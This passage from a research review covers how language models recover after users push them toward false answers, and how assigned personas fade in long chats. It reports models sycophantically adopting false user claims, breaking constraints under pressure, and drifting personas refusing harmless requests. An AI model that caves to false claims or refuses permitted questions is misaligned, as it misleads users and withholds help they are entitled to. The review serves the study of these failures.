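| Correct with no correction | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 |

The policy removed the two persistent falsehoods, but it also removed every successful correction. When a user has rightly corrected the model, the useful information is in the conversation, so a fresh context deletes it and puts the question to a model that was wrong at first. The researchers had set a limit in advance on how much the policy could damage genuine corrections, and the policy exceeded that limit.

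In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) took 81 questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly both times it was asked. Starting a fresh chat corrected none of the answers. When the user supplied the correct answer, the model gave it in 75% to 95% of cases, depending on the phrasing. A reset can restore only knowledge that the model had before an argument displaced it.

Keeping the conversation is not a safe alternative if a model accepts every correction. In a further test on 115 saved conversations from three small models, Dutta and colleagues had the user state the correct answer without support, and the models gave it in 108 cases. They also tested a false claim from the user, placed beside a verified passage that showed the true answer, and the models were correct in only 24 cases. The models mostly followed the user's latest claim, even when the evidence beside it contradicted it.

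Models differ in how readily they accept corrections. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B accepted 98.74% of valid corrections on a set of hard exam questions, and GPT-4o accepted 85.32%. Accepting corrections is useful only if the model can also reject false ones. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with users who were sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and only the GPT-6 models distinguished well between the two. Telling the models to change an answer only for reasons that could be checked mainly changed how readily they conceded, and made only one of them better at distinguishing right users from wrong ones.

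The same trade-off appears when the pressure comes from other models. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open models against groups of peers that were unanimously right or unanimously wrong. The strongest earlier method for reducing conformity helped the models keep 7.9 percentage points more of their own correct answers, but they accepted 15.3 points fewer of their peers' correct answers. Asking a model to reason before answering improved both figures, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, on exam subjects where the models could reliably work out the answer. On harder science questions and factual recall, it led to the same trade-off as the other methods.

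Besides losing corrections, deleting the conversation can make replies worse. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) replayed real conversations with different parts of the history removed, and reply quality fell substantially when they removed all of it. Deleting the conversation also may not help with the original error. In *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (2026), groups of AI agents received a correction after misleading exchanges, then made 62 of 120 decisions correctly with their dialogue kept and 57 of 120 with it cleared. The difference was not significant after statistical correction.

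Huang and colleagues found that replacing each of the model's past replies with a one-sentence summary took less compute and often worked as well as keeping the full history, or better. This edit would keep the user's false claims along with any genuine corrections, and a summary of a false reply could repeat the falsehood.

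## Retractions and instructions to ignore earlier pressure

Retractions and instructions to ignore an argument leave it in the context. Shnaidman compared several such messages with edits that remove the argument.

The experiment covers seven open models: three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, two of Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and Mistral 7B. Each model was tested on 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and 500 from MMLU-Pro, which has harder questions from many academic subjects, giving 14 model-benchmark pairs.

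### How much of the shift a reset leaves

For each question, one wrong option was chosen at random in advance, and the user argued for that option with every model. The user first said "I think the answer might be" that option, then claimed to be pretty sure, and finally said it was definitely correct. Each message repeated the whole question, and the model replied with a letter. The user sent all three messages even if the model gave in after the first. The user then mildly suggested that the model "maybe ignore" the preference, and after that sent a final message, whose wording varied between tests.

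The models did not write out a final answer. Shnaidman read off the probability that the next token would be each option's letter, and rescaled these so that the displayed options add up to 1:

probability of an option = probability of its letter ÷ sum of the probabilities of all displayed letters

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.30 to A, 0.10 to B and 0.10 to C, and the other 0.50 to tokens that aren't option letters. After rescaling, the three options have probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. This method can't detect abstention, because it drops any probability the model assigns to saying it isn't sure.

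The main measure, the hysteresis gap, is the probability of the wrong answer the model was pushed towards, measured after the attempt at recovery, minus the probability of that answer in a clean context with no argument before the question. This gap is the numerator of the retained share. Hysteresis is a physics term for an effect that outlasts its cause, as when iron stays partly magnetised after the magnet is removed.

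The table shows four pairs after the ordinary reset, in which the user tells the model to ignore the earlier preference. Shnaidman publishes the gaps but not the retained shares, so the last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Model and benchmark | Clean context | After the third push | After ordinary reset | Hysteresis gap | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, TruthfulQA | 0.166 | 0.897 | 0.665 | 0.499 | 68% |
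| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.096 | 0.926 | 0.107 | 0.011 | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MMLU-Pro | 0.084 | 0.957 | 0.356 | 0.272 | 31% |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU-Pro | 0.091 | 0.915 | 0.750 | 0.659 | 80% |

The same calculation for all 14 pairs gives these retained shares:

| Model | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4% | 31% |
| Mistral 7B | 34% | 80% |
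| Llama 3.1 8B | −8% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 67% | 93% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6% | 46% |

The reset therefore undid nearly all of the shift in some pairs and almost none of it in others. On TruthfulQA, the shift persisted most in the two smallest models. Gemma 2 9B's 6% is a share of a small shift, since three pushes had raised the wrong answer only from 0.087 to 0.239.

Answers to individual questions can remain shifted even when the share is near zero. For Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, the average gap of 0.011 is indistinguishable from zero (95% interval −0.016 to 0.038). But on 38.2% of the questions, the wrong answer was still more probable after the reset than in the clean context.

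Every model kept more of the shift on MMLU-Pro than on TruthfulQA. Across the seven models combined, 53% of the shift remained on MMLU-Pro and 26% on TruthfulQA. One likely reason is that the models knew less about the MMLU-Pro questions. In the clean context they answered between 27% and 46% of them correctly, so on most questions, returning fully to the starting point would mean returning to another wrong answer.

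Ignorance can't be the whole reason, because models also gave wrong answers to questions they had got right. Of the MMLU-Pro questions that Mistral 7B answered correctly in the clean context, it got 80.4% wrong after the pressure and reset. The figure for Qwen2.5-14B was 30.7%. Some of those correct answers will have been lucky guesses, as some were in the logic puzzles of Yang and colleagues.

### Retraction, verification and deletion compared

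Shnaidman tested eight ways of restoring the original answers without supplying new evidence. A pair counted as recovered if its results came close enough to those from the clean context on five measures.

| Operation | Part of the wording | Is the argument still in the context? | Pairs recovered, of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reset | "Ignore my earlier preference completely" | Yes | 2 |
| Retraction | "I was wrong earlier." | Yes | 2 |
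| System reset | "Ignore unsupported user claims" | Yes | 2 |
| Self-verification | "internally verify which option is factually correct" | Yes | 3 |
| Neutral summary | "Some answer options were discussed" | Only as a vague summary | 11 |
| Factual reconstruction | "Prior user claims: excluded as unsupported" | Only as a note that it took place | 12 |
| Truncation | "Ignore any earlier preference completely" | No | 14 |
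| Deletion | The question alone | No | 14 |

The system reset goes into the system prompt, which models are supposed to give more weight than a user's message. Gemma 2 has no separate system prompt, so for that model the instruction goes into the last user message. Factual reconstruction replaces the conversation with a short form that lists the question, the options and the evidence supplied so far, which is listed as "none".

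Deletion was almost certain to work because it leaves exactly the same prompt as the clean context and scoring is deterministic, so the two give the same probabilities. Truncation is a real but easy test. It adds a sentence about ignoring earlier preferences to a conversation that no longer contains any, and the result shows that this sentence does no harm by itself.

The summary fails in three pairs and the reconstruction in two. The user's claim can't be the cause, because neither text names the option that the user had pushed. The unusual format probably changed the models' accuracy or certainty enough to break one of the five limits.

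The self-verification prompt was a limited test of self-checking because the model couldn't write out any reasoning first. The prompt asks the model to check its answer internally and return only a letter, and the score is based on the very next token. Writing out reasoning had helped on some questions in the tests by Hussain and Nielbo.

### Near misses and clear failures

The five limits are tight. The hysteresis gap must be within 0.025 of zero, accuracy can be at most one percentage point below its clean value, and the average probability of the correct answer can be at most 0.025 below its clean value. The other two limits concern certainty. The model must not spread its probabilities much more evenly over the options than before, and the probability of its top option must not fall by more than 0.100.

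Qwen2.5-7B fails this test on TruthfulQA, although it kept only 1% of its shift. Its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 66.6%, as 51 answers changed from right to wrong and 34 changed from wrong to right.

The count of successes for the ordinary reset also doesn't quite match the published limits, which only Gemma 2 9B on TruthfulQA can satisfy. The second success seems to be Llama 3.1 8B on TruthfulQA, but its gap of −0.058 is too far from zero to qualify, although it is in the harmless direction.

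After the ordinary reset, though, the gap was at least 0.18 in ten of the 14 pairs. The other four pairs, all on TruthfulQA, retained between −8% and 6% of the shift. "Two of 14" therefore understates the success of the reset, which largely worked in four pairs and clearly failed in ten. Under a second rule of Shnaidman's, which allows a gap of up to 0.05 and a three-point loss of accuracy, three pairs pass for each of the four messages that keep the argument in the context.

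The published results include only these pass counts for retraction, the system reset and self-verification, not average gaps. A retraction could therefore have removed much more of the shift than the ordinary reset did and still have failed in 12 pairs. The experiment shows that a retraction seldom fully restores the clean-context answers, but not how much of the shift it removes.

The content of a correction can greatly affect whether a model recovers. In *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), a small model with its full history in context recovered from an error at a rate of 0.42 after a generic correction, but the rate fell to 0.04 as the error became entrenched over eight turns. With a directed correction, which points to the error, the rate fell only from 0.79 to 0.50. Adding unrelated filler between the error and the generic correction raised recovery from 0.17 to 0.50, which resembles the gain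 from neutral turns that Dutta and colleagues saw in their milder conversations. Shnaidman's retraction withdraws a "previous claim" without naming the option, and the user sends it almost directly after the argument.

*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tested the model MiniMax-M3 in two agent programs that save users' claims in notes for later chats. Explicitly editing the notes reduced later failures more than retracting the claim in conversation did. Two turns of editing lowered the failure rate from 35.3% to 29.9% in one program and from 36.5% to 30.9% in the other.

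### Removing the pushes one at a time

Shnaidman tested how much of the argument had to be removed by taking five pairs with large gaps and deleting the user's pushes in steps, strongest first. The final reset stayed the same.

| Pushes left in the context | Average hysteresis gap |
|---|---|
| Weak, medium and strong | 0.462 |
| Weak and medium | 0.408 |
| Weak only | 0.278 |
| None | 0.001 |

The tentative first push alone left 60% of the full gap. A developer who filtered out only the insistent messages would have missed most of the problem in these models. The test doesn't show what the strongest push would do alone, because it was always removed first.

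In the context surgery by Dutta and colleagues, by contrast, removing the last exchange, which contained the model's only false answer, helped as much as removing all the pressure. Shnaidman's user kept pushing, and the models may have given way well before the third push. If they mostly conceded at the first push, as the models tested by Yang and colleagues did, removing the last exchange left one or two false replies in the context. Shnaidman doesn't report when the models first gave way, so this is a guess.

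### Length, mention and labels

The length of the conversation doesn't explain the remaining gap, which was 0.303 after pressure but −0.007 after a neutral conversation with the same number of turns. The effect also occurred when the wrong answer wasn't tempting. In the one-third of questions where the pushed option was least plausible, its average probability was 0.0001 in the clean context and 0.23 after the pressure and reset.

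Shnaidman also replaced the argument with a single sentence that mentioned the wrong option. Shnaidman then added a scripted model reply with a promise to use only factual knowledge, followed by the same reset as before.

| Text before the reset | Average hysteresis gap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.002 |
| A quoted claim, with a warning that it isn't evidence | 0.046 |
| A statement that the option is unsupported or incorrect | 0.072 |
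| A remark that some people mention the option | 0.165 |
| The user's three pushes | 0.303 |

Shnaidman concludes that merely mentioning the false answer doesn't explain the main effect. The mention may still explain a large part of it. One passing remark left more than half the gap that the whole argument did, and the argument names the option three times and also contains the model's replies. Isolating the effect of advocacy would require a control that mentions the option equally often without arguing for it.

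A model that has answered B several times might also keep answering B whatever option the letter stands for. Shnaidman tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B by shuffling the letters after the argument. The model chose the old letter about as often as chance predicts (22.8% against 22.4% on TruthfulQA, and 11.8% against 11.1% on MMLU-Pro). It chose the pushed answer under its new letter 54.8% of the time on TruthfulQA and 59.8% on MMLU-Pro, so the influence is tied to the content of the answer. Without the shuffle, however, the model had chosen the pushed answer 73% and 81% of the time. Keeping the letters fixed may have strengthened the effect, or the shuffle may have disrupted the model's answering.

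### Trusted evidence

Of the messages that left the argument in place, the most effective was one in which the user again told the model to ignore the earlier preference, and also to use an added block of text labelled as trusted evidence.

| Average over all 14 pairs | Ordinary reset | Reset with trusted evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.368 | 0.929 |
| Probability of the pushed answer | 0.404 | 0.045 |
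| Hysteresis gap | 0.303 | −0.055 |
| Pushed answer ranked first | 41.2% | 4.3% |

Shnaidman generated the evidence automatically from the benchmark's reference material or its correct answer, and calls the test an upper bound. With the evidence, the models reached an accuracy of 0.903 on MMLU-Pro, more than twice their accuracy in a clean context. For most of the questions they got right, the evidence had therefore supplied an answer they didn't have, rather than returning them to what they would have answered before the argument.

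How well evidence works in practice then depends on whether it contains the answer. Tran gave models a single retrieved sentence on questions they had persistently answered wrongly. The sentence repaired 67% to 76% of the errors when it contained the correct answer, and at most 12% when it didn't. (The second figure rises to 16% under a different way of marking the replies.)

What the user says about the evidence also matters. In Shnaidman's test, the user endorses the evidence and disowns the earlier claim, and accuracy was 0.929. In the test by Dutta and colleagues, the user was still asserting the false claim, and a verified passage beside it seldom helped. Shnaidman's result may therefore owe as much to the user's retraction as to the evidence. A test that gave the model the evidence without the retraction would show which mattered more.

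### Newer models, open answers and the model's own replies

All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones probably resist better. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) tested agents with an outdated fact in memory beside the current one. Qwen2.5 answered all 74 questions correctly when an unrelated fact took the place of the outdated one, but only 33 when the outdated fact was there. Qwen3, the next generation, dropped from 74 to 65.

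In *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination* (2026), GPT-5.4 Mini never adopted a false premise planted in its conversation history. GPT-5.4 didn't adopt it in the normal test either, but its probabilities shifted. In a shortened test with elementary arithmetic, the planted premise cut the probability of the correct token by more than half, and GPT-5.4 gave the false answer.

Current models can still be very sensitive to what they have just read when they answer questions of judgement. In *Reading Too Much into Context*, Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) had models read accounts of defects and delays that added nothing to the facts of the case, then make an everyday organisational choice. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of choosing the less cautious option fell by 50 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.7's fell by 40. In five open models, an instruction to read such material critically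 reduced this shift by about 37%, but it did not reduce the opposite shift, which followed accounts of things going well. The study did not involve persuasive pressure, but the instruction, like a reset, was meant to counter the influence of earlier text, and it too removed only part of that influence.

The multiple-choice format is another limitation. Shnaidman also tried open-ended questions, found weaker results that varied more from model to model, and left them for future work. A model can easily repeat a letter, while writing out an answer gives it more opportunity to correct a mistake or to defend it.

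Shnaidman did not separate the effect of the model's own replies from the effect of the user's pushes. A method in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) could do so. It replays a finished conversation with the user's messages unchanged but replaces each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged". In 2,973 conversations where a user revealed a task piece by piece, this raised the average score by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. Much of the harm came from a few replies. Among 237 conversations chosen because the model had done worse than when given the full task at once, replacing a single reply improved the outcome in 63.7%.

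Other studies of ordinary tasks also found that a model's earlier replies can hurt its performance. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested three models on 48 tasks each. In 34 cases a model succeeded only when its earlier replies were absent, and in 5 only when they were present. Huang and colleagues found that removing a model's replies in multi-turn mathematics restored part of its lost performance.

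None of these users was arguing for a false answer. The closest evidence is still the test by Dutta and colleagues, in which rewriting the model's false statement as a quotation made little difference. Each of their conversations contained one false reply, while Shnaidman's can contain three or more identical ones in a row, which could have a larger effect.

### Why the two factual studies seem to disagree

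Dutta and colleagues found that Qwen 3.5 4B answered correctly in 93% of cases when they told it to set aside the user's claims. In Shnaidman's experiment, a similar instruction left more than half of the shift in place in five of the 14 pairs. Several differences in design could explain the different results, but no experiment has varied them one at a time.

Part of the disagreement comes from the measurement scale. When Dutta and colleagues looked at probabilities, they also found that some of the shift remained, with Qwen 3.5 4B keeping 42% of it. They measured log-probabilities, which magnify changes among small numbers. A wrong answer whose probability goes from 0.001 to 0.9 and back to 0.01 has kept 1% of its rise in probability but 34% of its rise in log-probability. On a log scale, Qwen2.5-7B's 1% on TruthfulQA might look much less like a full recovery.

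But the measure can't explain everything. After Shnaidman's ordinary reset, the answer the models had been pushed toward was their first choice 41.2% of the time, and a model asked for a letter would normally write its first choice. In Dutta and colleagues' log-probability run, the margin matched the written answer in 94.1% of Llama 3.2 3B's replies and 83.2% of Qwen 3.5 4B's.

Dutta and colleagues kept only questions that a model could already answer, between 1.5% and 20.9% of the total depending on the model. Shnaidman kept all questions, including those from MMLU-Pro, most of which the models got wrong from the start. This should make recovery look worse in Shnaidman's results. But Shnaidman's averages also include questions on which the model never gave in, which should make recovery look better, while Dutta and colleagues followed only the cases in which it did.

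Shnaidman's user also pressed for longer, making all three pushes on every question. Differences in wording may matter too. Shnaidman's ordinary reset refers to the user's "preference", which is an odd way to describe a claim about toads. The retraction does call it a claim, but no gap was published for the retraction, so the two can't be compared on that measure. In tests by Dutta and colleagues, rewording the question was enough to make Qwen 3.5 4B recover much less often.

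The two studies have no model in common, and model families did not perform consistently across them. Llama 3.2 3B was the worst at recovering in the main run by Dutta and colleagues, whereas Llama 3.1 8B was among the best in Shnaidman's study. The Qwen models did well in the first study and ranged from 1% to 76% retained in the second. Each study includes models that recover almost completely and models that hardly recover, so the contrast between the studies depends heavily on which models one compares.

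## Assigned personas that fade back to the default assistant

A persona like the ship's captain can fade even while the instruction to adopt it is still in the system prompt. Researchers measured this kind of drift in 2024, before most of the experiments on recovery from pressure.

### Two chatbots with different instructions

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of the same chatbot, each with its own system prompt, talk for eight rounds. For example, the copy playing the user might have to respond "with lots of joy", while the copy under test had to reply in French.

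After the conversation ended, the researchers went back to each round, replaced the user's message with a test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and generated a new reply. These replies never entered the conversation. A short program scored each reply from 0 to 1. For the French instruction, the score is the probability that the reply is in French, as estimated by language-detection software. The benchmark has 100 system prompts, covering languages, characters, answer formats, multiple-choice replies and memorised facts.

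Across 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023, followed its system prompt significantly less within eight rounds. GPT-3.5 Turbo followed its prompt more closely, but its score still fell by 10%.

The researchers also asked the model its partner's test question. Its score on the partner's instruction rose over the rounds, so the French speaker in the example would have become more joyful. To that extent, the model was drifting towards its partner rather than reverting to its default. The main score can't distinguish the two, because it would only show the French disappearing.

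### The system prompt's share of attention

To choose each next token, a model weighs all the earlier tokens in its context. The units that do this weighing are called attention heads. In each head the weights add up to 1, so the system prompt's share at position t is:

π(t) = sum of the attention weights on the system prompt's tokens

Li and colleagues measured how much attention one head of Llama 2 7B gave to the prompt across 12 conversations. The prompt's share stayed nearly flat while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between one turn and the next. They call this attention decay and suggest that it contributes to the drift. If the head had spread its weights evenly, the share would have fallen slightly with every token, and a 100-token prompt would have had 10% of the attention after 1,000 tokens and 5% after 2,000.

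Their theoretical explanation represents tokens as vectors in a transformer without feed-forward layers or normalisation. It assumes that the system prompt's vectors lie close to a narrow cone, and that the attention layers map vectors in the cone back into it. Each vector the model generates is then a positive combination of earlier ones, so the model's own text stays in or near the cone. The user's messages add vectors from outside the cone and widen it, which would explain why attention to the system prompt drops between turns.

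In the extreme case, the user's tokens point in random directions. The cone then fills the whole D-dimensional space, with probability at least 1 − η, once the user has written this many tokens:

n ≥ 4D + 2 log(1/η)

Llama 2 70B has D = 8,192, so this takes more than 32,000 tokens, about eight times the model's context window. The argument therefore supports the direction of the effect but gives little information about its speed. It also describes where the vectors can lie, but not how many lie in each part of the cone.

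### Three ways to strengthen the prompt

If the model attends too little to the prompt, forcing it to attend more should help. Li and colleagues propose a method called split-softmax, which replaces the prompt's share of attention, π, with π^k, where k is between 0 and 1, and scales down the other weights to match. With k = 0.5, a prompt that had 10% of the attention gets 32%.

They compared it with two other methods. System prompt repetition inserts the prompt again before some or all of the user's messages. Classifier-free guidance runs the model with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference, using a strength a of at least 1:

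log p(new) = log p(without prompt) + a × [log p(with prompt) − log p(without prompt)]

All three methods made Llama 2 70B less accurate on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, so the researchers compared them at the same loss of accuracy. Split-softmax kept the model at least as close to its instructions as the other two. Guidance worked very well in the first round, but its effect faded in longer conversations. Repetition did worse than split-softmax in early rounds and better in later ones, and it used up much of the context window.

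The split-softmax result is weak evidence that attention decay causes drift. Extra attention might strengthen an instruction even if something other than attention decay had weakened it. Split-softmax also did best relative to repetition in the early rounds, when the prompt had lost the least attention, and the comparison covers only five system prompts.

### Breaking an instruction while remembering it

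Later studies also find that models can usually still access the instructions they break. In *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?* (2025), models reproduced earlier instructions perfectly in 61% of cases and closely in most others, yet often failed to follow them. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) describes the same gap between recalling and following instructions in long dialogues.

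*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) tested seven models that had to keep to fixed constraints while developing research proposals over six turns. The user kept asking for more novelty or another component. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the share of runs in which a model stretched or broke a constraint it could still restate ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-5.4 as a stricter judge, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%.

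When the user only wrote "Continue", adherence averaged 3.66 out of 4, compared with 3.77 for a single reply and 3.45 under pressure. The stricter judge scored one of the seven models in the "Continue" runs, which could account for the whole difference between 3.66 and 3.77. Six turns without pressure may therefore have left adherence unchanged.

These results rule out simple forgetting but are compatible with attention decay, because a question about the instruction cues the model to attend to it, while a request for a better proposal does not.

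Other work suggests that the model's own replies affect whether an instruction lasts. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) found that rules that suppress a habit, such as using bullet points, decayed, while rules that add something to each reply persisted. The paper attributes the decay mainly to diluted attention, since by turn 25 a policy given at turn 2 competes with 23 turns of later text. The adding rules may persist because each compliant reply is an example for the next, although the experiment could not isolate this effect. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) directly measured attention to the model's own earlier replies and found that a training method reduced it.

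### Eight characters over 102 rounds

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tested what behavior replaces an assigned persona as it fades. They had seven models, ranging from small open ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash, play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt and the computer HAL 9000. They also ran each model through the same dialogues without a persona to measure the default assistant's behavior directly.

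The dialogues had 102 rounds and came in two kinds. In persona-directed dialogues, the user interviewed the character about its childhood, work and beliefs. In goal-oriented dialogues, the user made ordinary requests taken from real conversations, such as for a shortbread recipe or a plan for a four-day trip to Lyon.

The researchers cut each dialogue to ten evenly spaced lengths, from no rounds to the full dialogue, and placed each version before every test question. This let them ask hundreds of questions at each length without generating a new dialogue for every question.

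| Measure | Persona-directed dialogue | Goal-oriented dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity to the character's knowledge, style and identity | Falls | Falls further |
| Gap between its personality traits and the no-persona model's | Shrinks | Shrinks more |
| Quality of answers to questions about the character | Falls | Falls by a similar amount |
| Quality of answers to general requests | Rises to the no-persona level | Rises, then falls |
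| Refusal of harmful requests | Rises towards the no-persona level | Rises towards the no-persona level |
| Refusal of harmless requests | Rises | Does not rise |

Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, answered a question about how to kill someone painfully when it was asked at the start of the conversation, but refused outright after 102 rounds. On IFBench, a stricter test of formatting instructions, the personas mostly did worse than the no-persona model, but few of the changes over time were statistically significant.

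The refusal results are much more reliable than those for general requests. The judge model agreed with a human rater on 98% of refusals but on only 58% of comparisons between answers to general requests, which is little better than chance.

Larger models kept their personas better. The drop in quality on questions about the character was about 18 points smaller with each step up in size, from the smaller model in a family to the larger one and then to Gemini. Even the largest models lost some fidelity.

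### Evidence that the end point is the default

These models moved towards the no-persona model in their personality traits and in how often they refused harmful requests. If they had merely been getting worse, they would have moved away from their characters without moving towards anything in particular.

The personas' wording also drifted back towards the default assistant's. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used a program to find combinations of words that distinguished persona replies from no-persona replies at the start of the dialogues. For example, Gaston, the hunter from *Beauty and the Beast*, favoured "Magnificent", while the no-persona model used phrases like "As an AI". As the dialogues went on, the persona's patterns became rarer and the no-persona patterns became more common. By the last round, the program found 41% fewer distinguishing patterns (95% interval 36.5% to 45.7%).

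Refusals of harmless requests don't fit this pattern. The personas refused more of them than the no-persona model at the start, and the rate rose further in persona-directed dialogues. After the full interview, the Lestat persona described itself as "a safe and helpful AI assistant" and would not say what kind of drug crack is, though it answered that question after the goal-oriented dialogue. The interview seems to have left the model acting as a more cautious assistant than the real default.

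### Why the type of dialogue matters

Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that a model loses its assigned persona when it is given tasks, while being interviewed keeps it in character. The difference remained when they compared dialogues with the same number of tokens, so length alone doesn't explain it.

The model's earlier replies probably contribute. An interview fills the context with statements in Lestat's voice, whereas a shortbread recipe gives the model less to say in character. Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do* by writing the earlier replies into the conversation themselves. They gave four open models from 2024 a rule, such as starting every reply with a certain word, followed by up to 50 turns in which the replies attributed to the model either followed the rule or broke it.

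Compliance was much higher when the earlier replies had followed the rule. This mattered more than whether the rule appeared once at the start or in every user message. The two smaller models followed even an unstated rule if the earlier replies had followed it.

One lapse could undo that pattern. In a recovery test, all the replies followed the rule until the researchers inserted one that broke it, five turns before the final question. The results for Gemma 2 27B were:

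| Type of rule | 10 turns | 25 turns | 50 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style, such as using bullet points | 83.9% | 9.2% | 1.5% |
| Security and alignment, such as never using a certain word | 65.3% | 54.7% | 58.0% |

Compliance with style rules was far lower in the 50-turn conversation than in the 10-turn one, even though the longer conversation had 44 compliant replies before the lapse and the shorter one had only four. The number of compliant replies therefore can't be the only factor. The model may have relied more on its latest replies because the original instruction was further back. Gemma 7B showed no such decline, and its overall compliance was between 55% and 58% at all three lengths.

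The difference between the rows also fits a return to default behaviour. If a model no longer follows any instructions, its answers will rarely begin with "Indeed" but will often happen not to include the word "bomb". A rule that matches the model's default behaviour can therefore seem to last after it has stopped having any effect.

### Newer models and simpler rules

Newer models still drift from assigned personas. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Four judge models rated the student's symptoms from 0 to 54, using only the latest four turns. Over 28 turns, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6. The models therefore kept at most 28% of the persona, and less if the default assistant would score above zero. Reminders slowed the decline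 but did not stop it.

The published slopes imply that about 8 of the 20 points disappeared between the first and second ratings. Some of that drop may reflect ordinary conversation, since a student who has already described losing their homework has less reason to bring it up again. Leins and colleagues left out mild and default personas because earlier work had found little drift in them. We would expect little drift there if personas revert to the default, but a score that starts near zero also has little room to fall.

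Models also follow simpler instructions less reliably as conversations grow. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), a randomised trial of a chatbot for personal reflection, 82% of replies kept to the length limit early in a session and 62% did so after the fifteenth turn. The later figure covers only sessions that lasted that long, so the users may differ. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy fell by more than 11% over longer conversations when models had one constraint to follow, and by more than 40% when they had several. *ContextEcho* (2026) also found drift in long coding sessions, but only some models drifted substantially.

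### One movement or two

Personas may fade through the same process by which models recover from false answers. In both cases, text in the context moves the model away from its default behavior, and the model returns to it as that text loses influence. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) presents the related view that a model's character settles into the mode that training reinforced most, at least when no human takes part.

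*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) studied "Paul", an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. After the first turn, a software fault removed the persona entirely from the system prompt but kept the conversation. After some automated status checks, the agent began to treat Paul as somebody else.

When Fraile Navarro recreated the fault, 37 of 40 sessions failed in this or a similar way, but none of the 20 sessions that kept the persona in the system prompt did. Restoring the persona fixed 10 of 10 sessions. The conversation could also keep the persona going for a while, since none of 20 sessions lost it on the turn after a rich exchange with a human.

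Among agents that seemed to have recovered after the user contradicted them, only 1 of 18 still answered as Paul when asked who was speaking, compared with 17 of 17 when the persona was in the system prompt. This change could go unnoticed in normal conversation, and a test that checks only whether replies are appropriate would miss it.

Several results make it less certain that one process explains both fading personas and fading false answers. If both fade because context loses its influence over time, models that hold a persona longer should also hold a false answer longer. Larger models held personas better in the study by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, but in Shnaidman's experiment the smallest Qwen and Gemma models kept the most of the false answer. Shnaidman's user told the models to ignore the earlier preference, though, so the two results don't clearly conflict. Larger models may be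 better at following instructions, both to keep a persona and to disregard a claim. A fair comparison would test both effects in the same models, using only neutral turns.

Long conversations don't always move a model towards the default assistant either. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked a model's internal activity over conversations of up to 15 turns. The activity stayed close to the default assistant's when the subject was coding or writing, but moved well away in conversations about emotional problems or AI self-awareness.

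The default assistant's manner may help a false answer persist. The chatbot in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* had instructions not to be overly agreeable, yet it validated the user in 51.7% of its turns. When a blunt persona fades back to an agreeable default, the model has reverted, but it may also be more willing to keep giving the user a false answer, such as that toads aren't frogs.

An experiment could test both changes in one conversation. A researcher would assign the ship's captain persona, argue the model into the false claim about toads, then add neutral turns and measure the voice and the answer separately. If only the captain's voice or only the false answer disappeared, a general weakening of earlier text's influence could not explain both results. A second version would argue the captain out of an opinion that the persona holds and the default assistant does not. If the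 model returned to the captain's opinion after the pressure stopped, that would show that a model can revert to a standing instruction as well as to its default.

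## Reminders of the goal or persona

A developer who wants the ship's captain to stay in character can restate the instruction partway through the conversation. Li and colleagues tried this by repeating the whole system prompt. Two later experiments used only a few reminders per conversation. They also give some evidence about persistence, because researchers can check whether a reminder that pushes the model towards a stance still has an effect a few turns later.

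### Divergence from a reference model

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift settles at some level instead of continuing to grow as a conversation gets longer. One of their two tests used τ-bench, a benchmark in which one model plays a customer and another plays a service agent for a shop or an airline. The customer has a personality and a goal, such as exchanging a mechanical keyboard. The researchers measured drift in the customer and tested three open models from 2024 in that role: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 7B.

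At each turn, they compared the test model's probabilities for the next tokens with those of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. GPT-4.1 read the same conversation along with the customer's original goal. The measure is called KL divergence:

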